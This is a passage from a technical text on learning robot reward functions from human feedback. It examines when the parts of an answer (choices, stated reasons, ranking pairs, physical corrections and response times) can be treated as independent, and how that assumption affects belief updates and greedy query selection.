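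Which model the robot uses sometimes makes no difference to how it interprets an answer. Suppose two people have reward weights H1 = (2, 1, 1) and H2 = (1, 2, 1), and the feature difference between options A and B is ΔΦ = (1, 1, −1). The first two features favour A and the third favours B. Option A is better by 2 units of reward for both people, so each chooses it with probability 0.881, and the choice doesn't help the robot tell them apart.

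Suppose the person answers "A" and names the first feature. Under independence, someone with H1 names that feature with probability 0.576, and someone with H2 does so with probability 0.212. The strict dependent model excludes the third feature because it doesn't favour A, so the probabilities become 0.731 and 0.269. The ratio of the two probabilities is e in both models, so both raise the probability of H1 to 0.731.

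| Example | Bits from the choice alone | Bits from both parts, independent | Bits from both parts, strict dependent | H1 after "A, first feature", independent | H1 after "A, first feature", strict dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature favours each option | 0.160 | 0.287 | 0.160 | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| Signs unknown, options tied | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two features favour A, one favours B | 0 | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.731 | 0.731 |

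When the robot knows the signs of the weights, the strict dependent model implies that a reason adds information only if at least two features favour the chosen option. If only one does, the robot can already predict the reason from the choice.

### How the wrong model selects the wrong question

A robot uses its answer model first to score the candidate queries and then to interpret the person's answer. An error in the model therefore also affects which questions the person sees.

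In the running example, suppose the robot can ask a rich query about one of two pairs. The first is the original trade-off between smoothness and speed. In the second, A is better by 1.2 units on both features, so everyone should prefer A and only the reason they give is informative. To keep the strict dependent model usable, assume that someone who picks the worse option by mistake is equally likely to name either feature.

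| Pair | Score under independence (bits) | Score under the strict dependent model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A smoother, B faster, by 1 unit | 0.287 | 0.160 |
| A smoother and faster, by 1.2 units | 0.219 | 0.214 |

If the robot treats the answer parts as independent, it picks the trade-off pair. When the person's reasons actually follow from their choices, this question yields 0.160 bits, a quarter less than the 0.214 the robot could have obtained. The robot then updates its belief as if the answer had provided 0.287 bits, so its belief is too narrow when it chooses the next question.

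Treating the answer parts as independent does more harm in the unknown-sign example. The rich query scores zero, so the robot never asks it. Nobody would find this mistake by looking at the recorded answers, because the robot would have collected none for that query.

### Why conditional independence supports greedy selection

Picking the best question one at a time (greedily) is safe to the extent that answers have diminishing returns, meaning that an answer adds no more information later than it would have earlier. A measure with this property is called submodular.

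Conditional independence guarantees diminishing returns for information gain. Write I(w; a₂) for the information that a second answer would give about w on its own, and I(w; a₂ | a₁) for what it adds, on average, once the robot has the first answer. In terms of answer entropies, these are

I(w; a₂) = H(a₂) − H(a₂ | w)

I(w; a₂ | a₁) = H(a₂ | a₁) − H(a₂ | w, a₁).

Knowing the first answer cannot, on average, make the second harder to predict, so H(a₂ | a₁) ≤ H(a₂). If the answers are conditionally independent given the reward weights w, the first doesn't help predict the second once w is known, so H(a₂ | w, a₁) = H(a₂ | w). The information the second answer adds after the first, H(a₂ | a₁) − H(a₂ | w, a₁), is therefore at most what it would give alone, H(a₂) − H(a₂ | w). In the running example, one plain comparison gives 0.160 bits, and another with the same ΔΦ adds 0.127.

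Krause and Guestrin (2012) proved this result in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, while studying where to place sensors in a building. When the readings are independent given the quantity of interest, choosing sensors greedily yields at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the information from the best set of the same size. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless P = NP.

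Bıyık and colleagues use the same property to defend information gain for comparison queries. Under their theorem, the greedy robot may need about three times as many questions to get within 5 per cent of the best possible sequence. They say in the proof that mutual information is submodular, but do not state the condition this requires. Their answer model meets the condition because each answer depends only on w and the current query. A designer who changes the answer model cannot assume that the theorem still applies.

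Both guarantees also depend on averages over possible answers. Even with conditional independence, diminishing returns can fail along a particular sequence of answers. In the running example, the next comparison after one "A" is worth 0.127 bits. If the person then answers "B", the belief returns to 0.5 and the following comparison is worth 0.160 bits again. A proof for a robot that adapts to each answer would need diminishing returns after every possible history, and information gain does not have that property.

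### How dependence breaks the guarantee

In the unknown-sign example, the reason gives no information about w on its own but 1 bit after the choice, so its returns increase. Someone who knows w can't predict the reason until they hear the choice, which determines it, so the reason's entropy falls from H(f | w) = 1 bit to H(f | w, c) = 0. Krause and Guestrin's counterexample has the same structure. In it, the goal is to learn whether two fair coin flips differ. One flip gives no information about this, so both are needed.

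A short calculation shows when dependence makes parts overlap and when it makes them reinforce each other. The chain rule for information allows the robot to account for what w and c together reveal about f in either order. Setting the two orders equal gives

I(w; f | c) − I(w; f) = I(c; f | w) − I(c; f).

The left side is the change in the reason's value once the robot knows the choice. On the right, I(c; f | w) measures how well the choice predicts the reason when the reward is known, and I(c; f) measures how well it does so for the robot, which doesn't know the reward.

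In the example where one feature favours each option, these are 0.840 bits and 1 bit, a difference of −0.160 bits, so the reason loses all the value it had alone. In the unknown-sign example they are 1 bit and 0, so the reason gains 1 bit. The parts depend strongly on each other in both cases, so a robot that measured only the strength of the dependence could not tell whether it was overcounting or undercounting.

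Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, derives a related identity for a doctor choosing medical tests. If already having one test reduces the value of a second, having the second first would reduce the value of the first by the same amount. Bingham calls tests substitutes when they reduce each other's value and complements when they increase it. Complements also arise in less contrived cases than coin flips. If the target is the sum of two independent, normally distributed quantities and some noise, all with the same variance, each quantity alone gives 0.29 bits about the target and the two together give 0.79.

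Bingham uses a number γ, the submodularity ratio, to measure how far a problem departs from diminishing returns. It is the smallest value, over all sets of observations, of the sum of the separate gains divided by the joint gain. If all observations cost the same and the set is fixed in advance, greedy selection achieves at least a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) of the best result. With diminishing returns, γ is 1 and the fraction is 63 per cent. In the example of the sum, γ is about 0.74 and the fraction is 52 per cent. For the choice and reason in the unknown-sign example, γ = (0 + 0)/1 = 0, so the guaranteed fraction is zero.

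Mild dependence does less damage. *Greedy Modality Selection via Approximate Submodular Maximization* (2022) shows that if the dependence given the target never exceeds ε, the information an observation adds can grow by at most ε when it comes later. Greedy selection also often does well without any guarantee. In 4,000 small problems with unequal costs, Bingham found that a greedy rule reached the best attainable balance of information and cost in 97 per cent of them.

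A robot that always asks for the choice and the reason together avoids most of this difficulty, because it scores the whole answer (c, f) as one observation. The two parts may depend on each other in any way, and complete answers still have diminishing returns as long as they are independent of one another given w. The difficulty arises when the robot decides on the parts separately, for instance by asking "why?" only when the reason looks valuable enough. In the unknown-sign example, it would give the choice and the reason each a score of zero and ask for neither.

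A designer who needs a guarantee for dependent answers can change the selection rule instead. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) introduces a rule called equivalence class edge discounting (ECED) and proves that it comes close to the best policy when tests are both correlated and noisy. ECED requires a full model of how the answers correlate, which designers usually lack.

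### Adding an error term

The cheapest repair to the strict dependent model is to let the person name any feature by mistake. With probability 1 − ε they follow the strict model, and with probability ε they pick one of the d features at random:

P(f | c, w, q) = (1 − ε) × (strict model) + ε/d.

With ε = 0.1 and two features, "A, speed" now has a small probability under both H1 and H2. The reason "speed" is equally likely under each, so the robot ignores it and keeps the probability of 0.731 that it learned from the choice. In the unknown-sign example, "A, smoothness" raises the probability of H1 to 0.95 instead of 1, and the query provides 0.71 bits of information instead of 1.

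This error term assumes that the choice was right and the reason was wrong. Basu and colleagues considered the opposite mistake, where the person presses the wrong button and then names the right feature. A model of that mistake distinguishes the option the person meant to choose from the one they pressed, and assumes that the reason fits the intended option. Under this model, the answer "A, speed" shows that the person meant to choose B, and the probability of H1 falls to 0.269.

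So after one contradictory answer, the probability of H1 can be 0.731 or 0.269, depending on which part the robot treats as the mistake. If people press the wrong button as often as they name the wrong feature, the two effects cancel and the probability stays at 0.5. Treating the parts as independent also gives 0.5, so it handles contradictory answers sensibly in this case, but it still overcounts answers whose parts agree, which are far more common.

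Another version avoids the empty set and needs no separate ε. It keeps all the features in the sum but uses their signed contributions:

P(f | c, w, q) ∝ exp(β_f s_c w_f ΔΦ_f)

where s_c is 1 if the person chose A and −1 if they chose B. In the running example, someone who chooses A names smoothness with probability 0.953 under either hypothesis, so H1 again stays at 0.731. In the unknown-sign example, "A, smoothness" raises it to 0.881. The cost is that a single number, β_f, now determines both how often people name a feature that contradicts their choice and how reliably they pick the largest of the features that support it. Those two abilities may well differ.

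### Modelling what the parts share

The parts of an answer can also depend on each other because something other than the reward affects both. A person who didn't notice that B was faster will neither choose B for its speed nor name speed. A designer can represent this with a hidden variable z for what the person noticed:

P(c, f | w, q) = Σ_z P(z) × P(c | w, z, q) × P(f | w, z, q).

The parts are independent once both w and z are known, but the robot never observes z, so they depend on each other given w alone.

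This can greatly reduce how much information a reason provides. Suppose a person notices only one of the two features, with equal probability for each, judges the options by that feature and then names it. A person who notices smoothness chooses A with probability 0.881 under H1 and 0.731 under H2. They name smoothness in either case, so "A, smoothness" raises the probability of H1 only from 0.5 to 0.546, whereas under independence it would rise to 0.881. The expected information falls from 0.287 to 0.026 bits because the reason mostly reveals which feature the person noticed, and only slightly what they value.

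The hidden variable makes the model hard to specify because the designer has to say how often each pattern of attention occurs. With seven features, there are 127 patterns in which a person notices at least one. A robot that tried to learn all those probabilities along with w would need far more answers than most people would give.

Merker and colleagues avoid the sum by trying to control attention instead of inferring it. Their answer model for comparisons gives every feature its own coefficient in every query:

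P(A | w, q) = 1/(1 + exp(−Σ_i β_i w_i ΔΦ_i)).

A coefficient of zero removes a feature from the comparison, as if the person had not seen it. Before each query, the robot tells the person which features it is unsure about, asks them to focus on those, and then sets the coefficients of the other features to zero. The same idea could work for a rich query, since the same coefficients would apply to both the choice and the reason.

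Controlling attention also has drawbacks. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, guided answers helped early. But when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the learned reward improved for a few questions and then got worse, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. The method also depends on people following the instruction. If someone keeps weighing all the features, the robot will misinterpret their answers.

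### Giving one part less weight

A designer who suspects dependence but cannot model it can keep the product and reduce the influence of the reason:

P(c | w, q) × P(f | w, q)^k, with k between 0 and 1.

At k = 1 this is the independent model, and at k = 0 the robot ignores the reason. No single value suits every query. The right value is 0 when one feature favours each option, and 1 when two features favour A and one favours B. H1 should rise to 0.731 in both examples, but a compromise of k = 0.5 raises it to 0.818 in the first and 0.622 in the second. The designer could set k separately for each query, but would need to know when the choice implies the reason, and a designer who knows that can write down the dependent model.

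Statisticians call a product of this kind a composite likelihood. They use it when they know the probability of each piece of the data but not of all the pieces together. *Bayesian Inference from Composite Likelihoods, with an Application to Spatial Extremes* (Cooley, Davison and Ribatet, 2009) uses one for extreme rainfall around Zurich, because the probabilities could be calculated only for pairs of locations. In a simulated test with 20 locations, each measurement entered 19 pairs. The resulting belief peaked in roughly the right place but was much too narrow, because the calculation treated each appearance of a measurement as new data.

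Their simplest correction raises the entire product to a power k, which they calculate from two matrices. One, H, is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, which shows how precise the data appear to be. The other, J, is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope, which shows how much the data really fluctuate. With p unknown parameters,

k = p / (λ₁ + … + λ_p)

where the λs are the eigenvalues of H⁻¹J. If the pieces really are independent, H and J are equal, every λ is 1 and k = 1. The correction then changes nothing, which is what *Adjusted composite likelihood for robust Bayesian meta-analysis* (2021) asks of any reasonable adjustment.

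The formula gives the right result for the running example. When the choice implies the reason, the independent model counts every preference twice. This doubles the curvature and quadruples the variance of the slope, so λ = 2 and k = 1/2 along the only direction the answers give information about. Raising the whole product to the power 1/2 turns odds of e² into odds of e, which gives H1 a probability of 0.731.

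The same power applies to every parameter, though double counting may affect some weights more than others. Cooley and colleagues' other correction stretches the belief by a different amount in each direction around its peak. *Calibrated Bayesian inference for random fields on large irregular domains* (2025) warns that this moves every peak except the highest, and so may not suit a belief with several peaks. Beliefs about reward weights can easily have several. Under the independent model used here, the reasons give information only about the sizes of the weights, not their signs, so a belief based mainly on reasons has mirror-image peaks at positive and negative values.

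Both corrections need repeated data to estimate J. With seven driving features, J contains 28 separate numbers, and 20 answers from one user are too few to estimate them well. A designer would have to estimate them from pilot users and assume that new users make similar mistakes.

Lowering the weight also cannot recover information lost by treating the parts as independent. In the unknown-sign example, the product is 0.25 for every answer under both hypotheses, so raising it to any power still gives both hypotheses the same likelihood.

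Peng and colleagues use weights of this kind in their combined loss. Minimising that loss is the same as maximising a product in which the choices have exponent 1 − λ and the feature preferences have exponent λ, where λ is now their mixing number. Their best value, 0.5, gives both the same exponent, so the product has its maximum at the same reward weights as the plain independent product. Any overconfidence from double counting would not show in their results, because they fit a single reward function instead of a belief, but it would show once a robot used such a model to decide what to ask next.

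### Conditions that favour each model

The wording of the robot's question strongly affects how much the feature a person names depends on their choice. Few people asked "Why did you choose A?" will justify the choice with a feature on which A is worse, but someone asked "Which of these features matters most to you here?" could name speed after choosing the slower trajectory. Basu and colleagues asked which feature was most responsible for the person's preference, which is closer to asking for a justification. Peng and colleagues also ask what was important for that particular decision, and Hwang and colleagues train their network so that the stated reason accounts for the choice.

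Basu and colleagues' pilot study is weak evidence that the two parts come from one process. They fitted a rationality coefficient of 1.6 to people's comparisons when they asked for the choice alone and 5.65 when they also asked for a feature. People may have compared the trajectories feature by feature because they knew they would have to give a reason. Basu and colleagues suggest instead that the pairs in the rich queries were easier, and the pilot cannot distinguish between these explanations.

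Treating the two parts as independent is the better approximation when mistakes in them have separate causes, such as a slip of the finger in one and a confusing label in the other. Asking the feature question before the choice, or on a later screen that doesn't show the choice, should make separate causes more likely. The independence assumption is also accurate enough when several features favour the option people usually choose, and its simplicity is then a good reason to use it.

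A dependent model with an error term is better when the robot asks for a justification, when its pairs mostly trade one feature against another, or when it doesn't know the sign of an important weight. In the last case, the model can provide information that no amount of down-weighting would recover.

A designer who cannot tell which model fits can calculate each query's score under both and use the lower score. In the earlier choice between two pairs, the trade-off pair would score 0.160 and the other 0.214, so the robot would ask about the second pair, which is informative under both models. This rule would never select the unknown-sign query, so the robot should first learn the signs from plain comparisons that differ in one feature at a time.

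## Where independence has been tested: rankings, corrections and response times

Basu and colleagues suggested a dependent model for rich queries but did not test it. Better evidence about the independence assumption comes from other feedback in which one person's responses are closely connected, such as the pairs within a ranking or successive pushes on a robot's arm.

### Rankings and the pairs inside them

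A person who ranks K trajectories from best to worst implicitly answers K(K − 1)/2 comparison queries. The standard model of rankings, Plackett–Luce, treats the task as a series of best-of-the-rest choices. The person picks the best trajectory, then the best of those that remain, and so on, following the best-of-K formula each time. For three trajectories with rewards R_A, R_B and R_C,

P(A, then B, then C | w) = exp(βR_A) / [exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B) + exp(βR_C)] × exp(βR_B) / [exp(βR_B) + exp(βR_C)].

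If options A, B and C are equally good, the first pick has probability 1/3 and the second 1/2, so each of the six rankings has probability 1/6. A robot that treated the three pairs as independent comparisons would give each ranking probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The six rankings would then add up to 6/8, with the remaining 2/8 assigned to two impossible cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse).

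*Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) gives an equivalent description of the model that explains why the pairs depend on each other. A person perceives each option's reward with its own random error and sorts the options by perceived reward. If A, B and C are equally good and A beats B, the person has probably overestimated A, so the probability that A also beats C rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

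In the running example, let option C be neither smooth nor fast, so that the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 under H1 and 1, 2 and 0 under H2. With β = 1, the ranking "A, B, C" has probability 0.486 under H1 and 0.216 under H2, which raises the probability of H1 from 0.5 to 0.693. Multiplying the probabilities of the three pairwise comparisons instead raises it to 0.731. The product treats A's wins over B and C as separate evidence, although one overestimate of A could have caused both.

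*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares two ways of estimating reward weights from rankings that follow the Plackett–Luce model. One maximises the probability of the whole rankings. The other splits each ranking into pairs and fits them as if they were independent comparisons. The paper proves that both estimates approach the true weights as the number of rankings grows, but that the whole-ranking estimate varies less in large samples. In simulations with three weights and up to 500 rankings, the whole-ranking estimate had the smaller error for rankings of four options, and the gap was larger for rankings of nine.

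The loss from splitting a ranking is easiest to calculate when all the options are equally good. For each ranking, the table gives the number of truly independent comparisons that would determine the weights equally well, with each pair drawn at random from the same options.

| Options ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Value when fitted whole | Value when split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
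| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

The general formulas are 2 × [(1 − 1/2) + (1 − 1/3) + … + (1 − 1/K)] for the whole ranking and 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) for the split one. A ranking's value therefore grows roughly in proportion to K, while the number of pairs grows with K². Negahban and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with many users, where ranking k items reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of k.

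Splitting a nine-way ranking into 36 pairwise comparisons loses only about 12 per cent of its information. The split is more harmful when a robot maintains a belief about the reward weights, because the robot updates that belief as if it had 36 independent comparisons when it has the equivalent of 10.8. The composite-likelihood correction from the previous section would raise the product of the pairwise likelihoods to the power 10.8/36 = 0.3.

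Under the Plackett–Luce model, pairs in a ranking that have no option in common, such as A against B and C against D, are independent given the reward. In the perceived-reward description, this is because such pairs share no errors. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses this known property, which lets one ranking of K options replace K/2 comparison queries.

Wang and colleagues warn that this benefit may be an artefact of the model. If a person with weights H1 ranks two copies of A and two copies of B, the model treats the two A-against-B pairs as independent and gives them only a 0.607 probability of coming out the same way. A real person would almost certainly rank both copies alike, so the second pair would add nothing.

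Developers of language models have split rankings into pairs on a large scale. To train InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to rank several responses to the same prompt, then fitted a reward model to all the pairs. They reported that pairs from the same labelling task were strongly correlated, and that shuffling all the pairs into a single dataset made the reward model overfit after one pass. They solved this by processing each task's pairs together and dividing the loss by the number of pairs. This kept long rankings from having more influence than short ones, but it still did not model each ranking as a whole.

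*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes plain two-way choices as the typical data for training language models from human feedback. Such a dataset contains no rankings to split, but choices about the same prompt or by the same person may still be correlated.

### A series of pushes

Physical corrections can depend on each other because people plan ahead. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which two robot arms carried a nearly full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. A person had to redirect the arms without squeezing or stretching the bag, but could push only one arm at a time. The first push therefore distorted the bag, and the second restored its shape.

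A model that treats corrections as independent evaluates each push by the trajectory it immediately produces. The bag is distorted on the trajectory after the first push, so the robot infers that the person doesn't mind distortion. The second push is evidence against this inference, but may not be enough to reverse it.

Li and colleagues' model scores the series as a whole. After n pushes, the score for weights w is

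D(w) = Σ_i α^(n−i) × w·Φ_i − γ Σ_i |u_i|²

where Φ_i is the list of feature totals for the planned trajectory after push i, and u_i is the force of that push. The number α reduces the influence of earlier trajectories, and γ is the cost of physical effort. The probability of the series is then approximately

P(u₁, …, u_n | w) ≈ exp(D(w) − D*(w))

where D*(w) is the highest score that any series of n pushes could have achieved under w. The subtraction matters because it compares the person's pushes with what was possible. If every good way of moving the bag starts by distorting it, a first push that does so is no evidence of indifference. Finding D*(w) is slow, so the program calculates it before the task for a set of candidate weights, trying random timings for the pushes and optimising the forces for each. During the task it only has to calculate D(w).

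For example, suppose a person can push or wait at each of two moments. One push gives one unit of progress and one unit of distortion, and two pushes give two units of progress and no distortion. A careful person values progress at 1 and distortion at −2, and a careless person values them at 1 and 0. The robot gives each type a probability of 0.5 and then sees two pushes.

| | First push, independent | Second push, independent | Product | Both pushes, scored as a series |
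|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.269 | 0.953 | 0.256 | 0.738 |
| Careless | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.534 | 0.598 |

The independent model lowers the probability that the person is careful from 0.5 to 0.324, while scoring the series with α = 0.5 and no cost of effort raises it to 0.552. Both calculations add up the scores of all four possible series. Li and colleagues' approximation uses only the best series and would leave the probability at 0.5, since two pushes are best for both types of person.

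In the experiment, nine people each tried five times to correct the robots. Li and colleagues told them which preferences to convey, and the robots had to identify these from three candidate sets of weights. The sequence model was right 82 per cent of the time. A model that used only the final trajectory was right 53 per cent of the time, and the independent model was right 31 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give (33 per cent). The independent model sometimes rated the correct weights most likely at first, then switched to incorrect ones as more pushes arrived.

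The final trajectory was also a poor guide to what the person wanted, because they could not fix everything at once. The arms were in the right place on some stretches and the bag had the right shape on others. In a browser simulation with 15 people, the final-trajectory model did about as well as the sequence model with one robot to correct, but much worse with two.

Li and colleagues' results are strong evidence that the independence assumption can fail badly with real people. The size of the failure generalizes less well, because the bag task made it impossible to improve one thing without temporarily spoiling another. Choosing among three candidates is also much easier than estimating continuous weights.

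### What the time taken to answer adds

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, and a robot can record their response times without asking anything extra. The drift-diffusion model describes the choice and its timing together. The person accumulates noisy evidence about which option is better:

E(t) = μt + B(t), with μ = w·ΔΦ.

The drift μ is the difference in reward, and B(t) is random noise whose variance grows by one unit per unit of time. The evidence starts at zero. The person chooses A when it reaches an upper barrier at a, and B when it reaches a lower barrier at −a. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the resulting formulas:

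P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−2aμ))

average time = a × tanh(aμ)/μ, or a² if μ = 0.

The first is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 2a, so someone with higher barriers waits for more evidence and answers more reliably.

In this model, the choice and the time are independent given the reward. To see why, start with a person who has no preference. Because the barriers are symmetric, this person is equally likely to choose A or B at any moment. Adding a drift of μ multiplies the probability of each path that ends at time t with evidence E by exp(μE − μ²t/2). The odds of A over B among answers given at time t are therefore

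exp(μa − μ²t/2) / exp(−μa − μ²t/2) = exp(2aμ).

Response time cancels out, so quick and slow answers to the same question are equally reliable. Across different questions, slower answers are more often wrong, because people take longer and make more mistakes when the options are close.

A robot can therefore multiply the probability of the choice by the probability of the time. The time depends on μ², so it indicates how strong a preference is but not its direction. The time adds nothing in the running example, where the reward gap has the same size under H1 and H2. It does matter when the robot is deciding between H1, with a gap of 1 in favour of A, and the weights (4, 1), with a gap of 3. With a = 0.5, the choice "A" alone raises the probability of (4, 1) from 0.5 to 0.566. If the person took 0.1 units of time, the probability rises to 0.646, and if they took 0.5 units, it falls to 0.269.

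Response times can also separate the strength of a preference from the consistency of the answers, which comparisons alone cannot do. Someone with a reward gap of 1 and barriers at 0.5 chooses A exactly as often as someone with a gap of 0.5 and barriers at 1, but the second person takes four times as long on average (0.924 time units versus 0.231). This works only if both people's evidence is equally noisy.

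Response times help most when the choice is almost certain, and do not help when the two options have equal reward. If someone picks A nearly every time, more choices reveal little about how strongly they prefer it. Sawarni and colleagues proved that the variance of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true weights, but only linearly when response times are included. For a single feature and a = 1, their formulas imply that a robot without response times needs 1.8 times as many answers as one with them at a reward gap of 1, and 34 times as many at a gap of 3.

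Sawarni and colleagues' method uses the fact that, when a = 1, the reward difference equals the average choice (counting A as 1 and B as −1) divided by the average response time. Because a bad estimate of the average time would make the reward wrong too, they add a correction to the loss so that small errors in the estimated time have almost no effect on the reward.

In one test with 2,000 simulated comparisons and barriers at 2.5, adding response times halved the error in the learned reward, from 20.2 to 10.1, and reduced regret by less, from 0.376 to 0.309. Another test used real images and prompts, but a published scoring model supplied the rewards and the drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the response times. Because all the response times in the paper are simulated, the tests show what the method can do if people follow the model, but they don't test that assumption.

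*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) presents an earlier algorithm that lets the learner pick its own questions. The setting is linear bandits, in which the learner repeatedly selects among options whose rewards are weighted sums of features. According to Sawarni and colleagues, the algorithm needed substantially less data when it used response times along with choices than when it used choices alone. However, its guarantee is for a learner that asks the same question many times, which would suit a laboratory better than a home.

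### When choice and time stop being independent

The proof above requires an unbiased start and fixed barriers. If the robot preselects option A, the person may start closer to A's barrier. Quick answers will then favour A more than slow ones do, and the robot will infer a strong preference from what is only a habit of accepting the default. If a person becomes impatient and settles for less evidence as time passes, the barrier a shrinks, and so do the odds exp(2aμ). Slow answers to a given question are then less reliable than quick ones.

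Independence also implies that, for the same question, wrong answers should take as long as right ones. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, note that on difficult tasks errors are often faster than correct answers. An extended version of the drift-diffusion model explains this by letting the starting point vary randomly between trials. When a person happens to start near the wrong barrier, they are likely to make a mistake, and to do so quickly.

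The simple model can still be useful. Echenique and colleagues applied it to an existing experiment in which people chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. They fitted it to each person's first 100 choices and predicted 40 others, with an average error rate of 6 per cent. Using response times improved the predictions and made people appear more patient.

Response times were much less useful for comparing pieces of text. ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, uses response times without assuming a drift-diffusion model. It sorts one person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and fits that order with a Plackett–Luce model. Each comparison's score is the predicted reward gap in favour of the chosen option, so training pushes quick choices towards larger gaps. A dummy item with a score of zero always comes last, which keeps the predicted gaps positive. With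 only one comparison, the probability is exp(s)/(exp(s) + 1), where s is the gap, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

Sorting each person's answers separately deals with another kind of dependence. Some people answer every question slowly, and a robot that doesn't adjust for this would treat each slow answer as independent evidence of a weak preference. In simulations that included these differences in speed, ResponseRank matched a model trained on choices alone with 61 to 83 per cent as much data.

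Kaufmann and colleagues then used MultiPref, a dataset of judgements by 227 people on responses from language models. Ranking by response time did poorly. Ranking by agreement among the four people who judged each pair did better, raising the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points over using choices alone. Response times probably did poorly because they included the time annotators spent rating the strength of their preference and justifying it. Response times would be similarly hard to interpret when a robot shows trajectories, as some people answer before the motion ends and others replay it.

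### Choosing how to respond

As the previous section mentioned, a person's decision to give one kind of feedback instead of another is also evidence about the reward. Jeon and colleagues call this decision a meta-choice and model it with the same exponential formula as a choice between trajectories:

P(type i | w) = exp(β₀ r_i) / Σ_j exp(β₀ r_j)

where r_i is the reward that the person expects from giving feedback of type i, and β₀ is the rationality coefficient for this decision. The robot multiplies this by the usual probability of the answer within that type.

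Suppose the carrying robot shows two trajectories that pass equally close to the user. The user can either pick one or push the arm onto a path that stays away from them, which lowers the reward by one unit because the motion is less smooth. The robot assigns equal probability to the user not minding closeness and to closeness lowering their reward by 3 units. With β₀ = 1, the user makes the correction with probability 0.881 if they mind closeness and 0.269 if they don't.

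If the user picks a trajectory instead of pushing, their choice gives no evidence about whether they mind closeness, since both options are equally close. But not pushing lowers the probability that they mind from 0.5 to 0.140. If they do push, the probability rises to 0.766, before the robot considers the direction of the push.

Jeon and colleagues point out a similar inference in language, where the other things a person could have said help show what they probably meant. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

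This reasoning requires the robot to know which options the person seriously considered. A user whose hands are full, or who doesn't know that the arm can be pushed, reveals nothing about closeness by answering the comparison, and the robot would draw a false conclusion. The form of feedback also reveals nothing about closeness when the robot selects it, because it then reflects only the robot's current belief. Jeon and colleagues also tested that arrangement in simulation, with the robot maximising information gain, and found that demonstrations were best early on and comparisons later.

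### When more data corrects the error

The effect of wrongly assuming independence depends largely on whether the model of each separate response is correct. In the Plackett–Luce model, each pair in a ranking, considered alone, follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Multiplying the pairs' probabilities overstates the evidence, but the estimated weights still approach the true ones. In the grocery-bag task, the model of a single push is wrong because it ignores the push the person intends to make next, so more data of the same kind makes the robot surer of the wrong weights.

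Assuming independence is harmless for comparisons that share no options, and for choices and response times under the basic drift-diffusion model, provided that people behave as those models describe. It wastes information when a robot splits up a ranking or ignores the user's decision to make a correction. It is misleading when one response makes sense only as preparation for another.

With rich queries, wrongly assuming independence may or may not bias the robot's estimate. If people follow the strict dependent model, someone with weights H1 in the running example names smoothness 73.1 per cent of the time, as the independent model predicts. The robot becomes overconfident, but its estimate is not biased. In the earlier three-feature example, where two features favour A and one favours B, someone following the dependent model names the first feature 64 per cent of the time, while the independent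 model predicts 58 per cent. A designer can look for such gaps in a pilot study by comparing how often people name each feature with the independent model's predictions, without modelling how the reason depends on the choice.

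## Fitting the model of the person: noise, skipped answers and attention

A pilot study that counts how often people name each feature can also show how noisy their answers are. The worked examples so far assumed a value for the rationality coefficient β, but on a real robot someone has to estimate it. Each part of the answer needs its own estimate, because people may be better at choosing a trajectory than at explaining the choice.

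### Estimating β from a pilot

Suppose the designer already knows a participant's weights w. The usual estimate of β_c, the coefficient for the choice, is the value that makes the participant's recorded choices most probable:

β̂_c = the β that maximises Σ_i log [1/(1 + exp(−β s_i w·ΔΦ_i))]

where s_i is 1 if the participant chose A in query i and −1 if they chose B. For the named feature, the estimate is

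β̂_f = the β that maximises Σ_i log [exp(β |w_f ΔΦ_f|) / Σ_j exp(β |w_j ΔΦ_j|)]

where f is the feature named in query i, and the feature differences are those of that query.

For example, a participant with weights H1 = (2, 1) answers 20 comparisons. In ten of them, the better option has a reward one unit higher than the other, and the participant picks it seven times. In the other ten, the difference is two units, and the participant picks the better option nine times.

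| β tried | Log-probability of the 20 choices |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10.37 |
| 1 | −9.40 |
| 2 | −11.45 |

A finer search puts the maximum at β = 1.01, but with only 20 answers, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.8. If the participant had picked the better option all 20 times, the estimate would have been infinite, and the robot would then treat the next mistake as impossible. A designer can avoid this by starting with a belief over β that makes very large values unlikely.

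The estimate for the named feature works the same way. In the one-unit pairs, smoothness contributes 2 units and speed 1, so this participant should name smoothness with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β_f)). If the participant names it in eight of ten pairs, β̂_f = ln(8/2) = 1.39.

Fitting β is difficult because it requires knowing w. In their pilot, Basu and colleagues first estimated each person's weights, then asked new questions in different traffic situations and fitted β to the answers. Any error in the estimated weights makes some correct answers look like mistakes, which tends to lower β̂.

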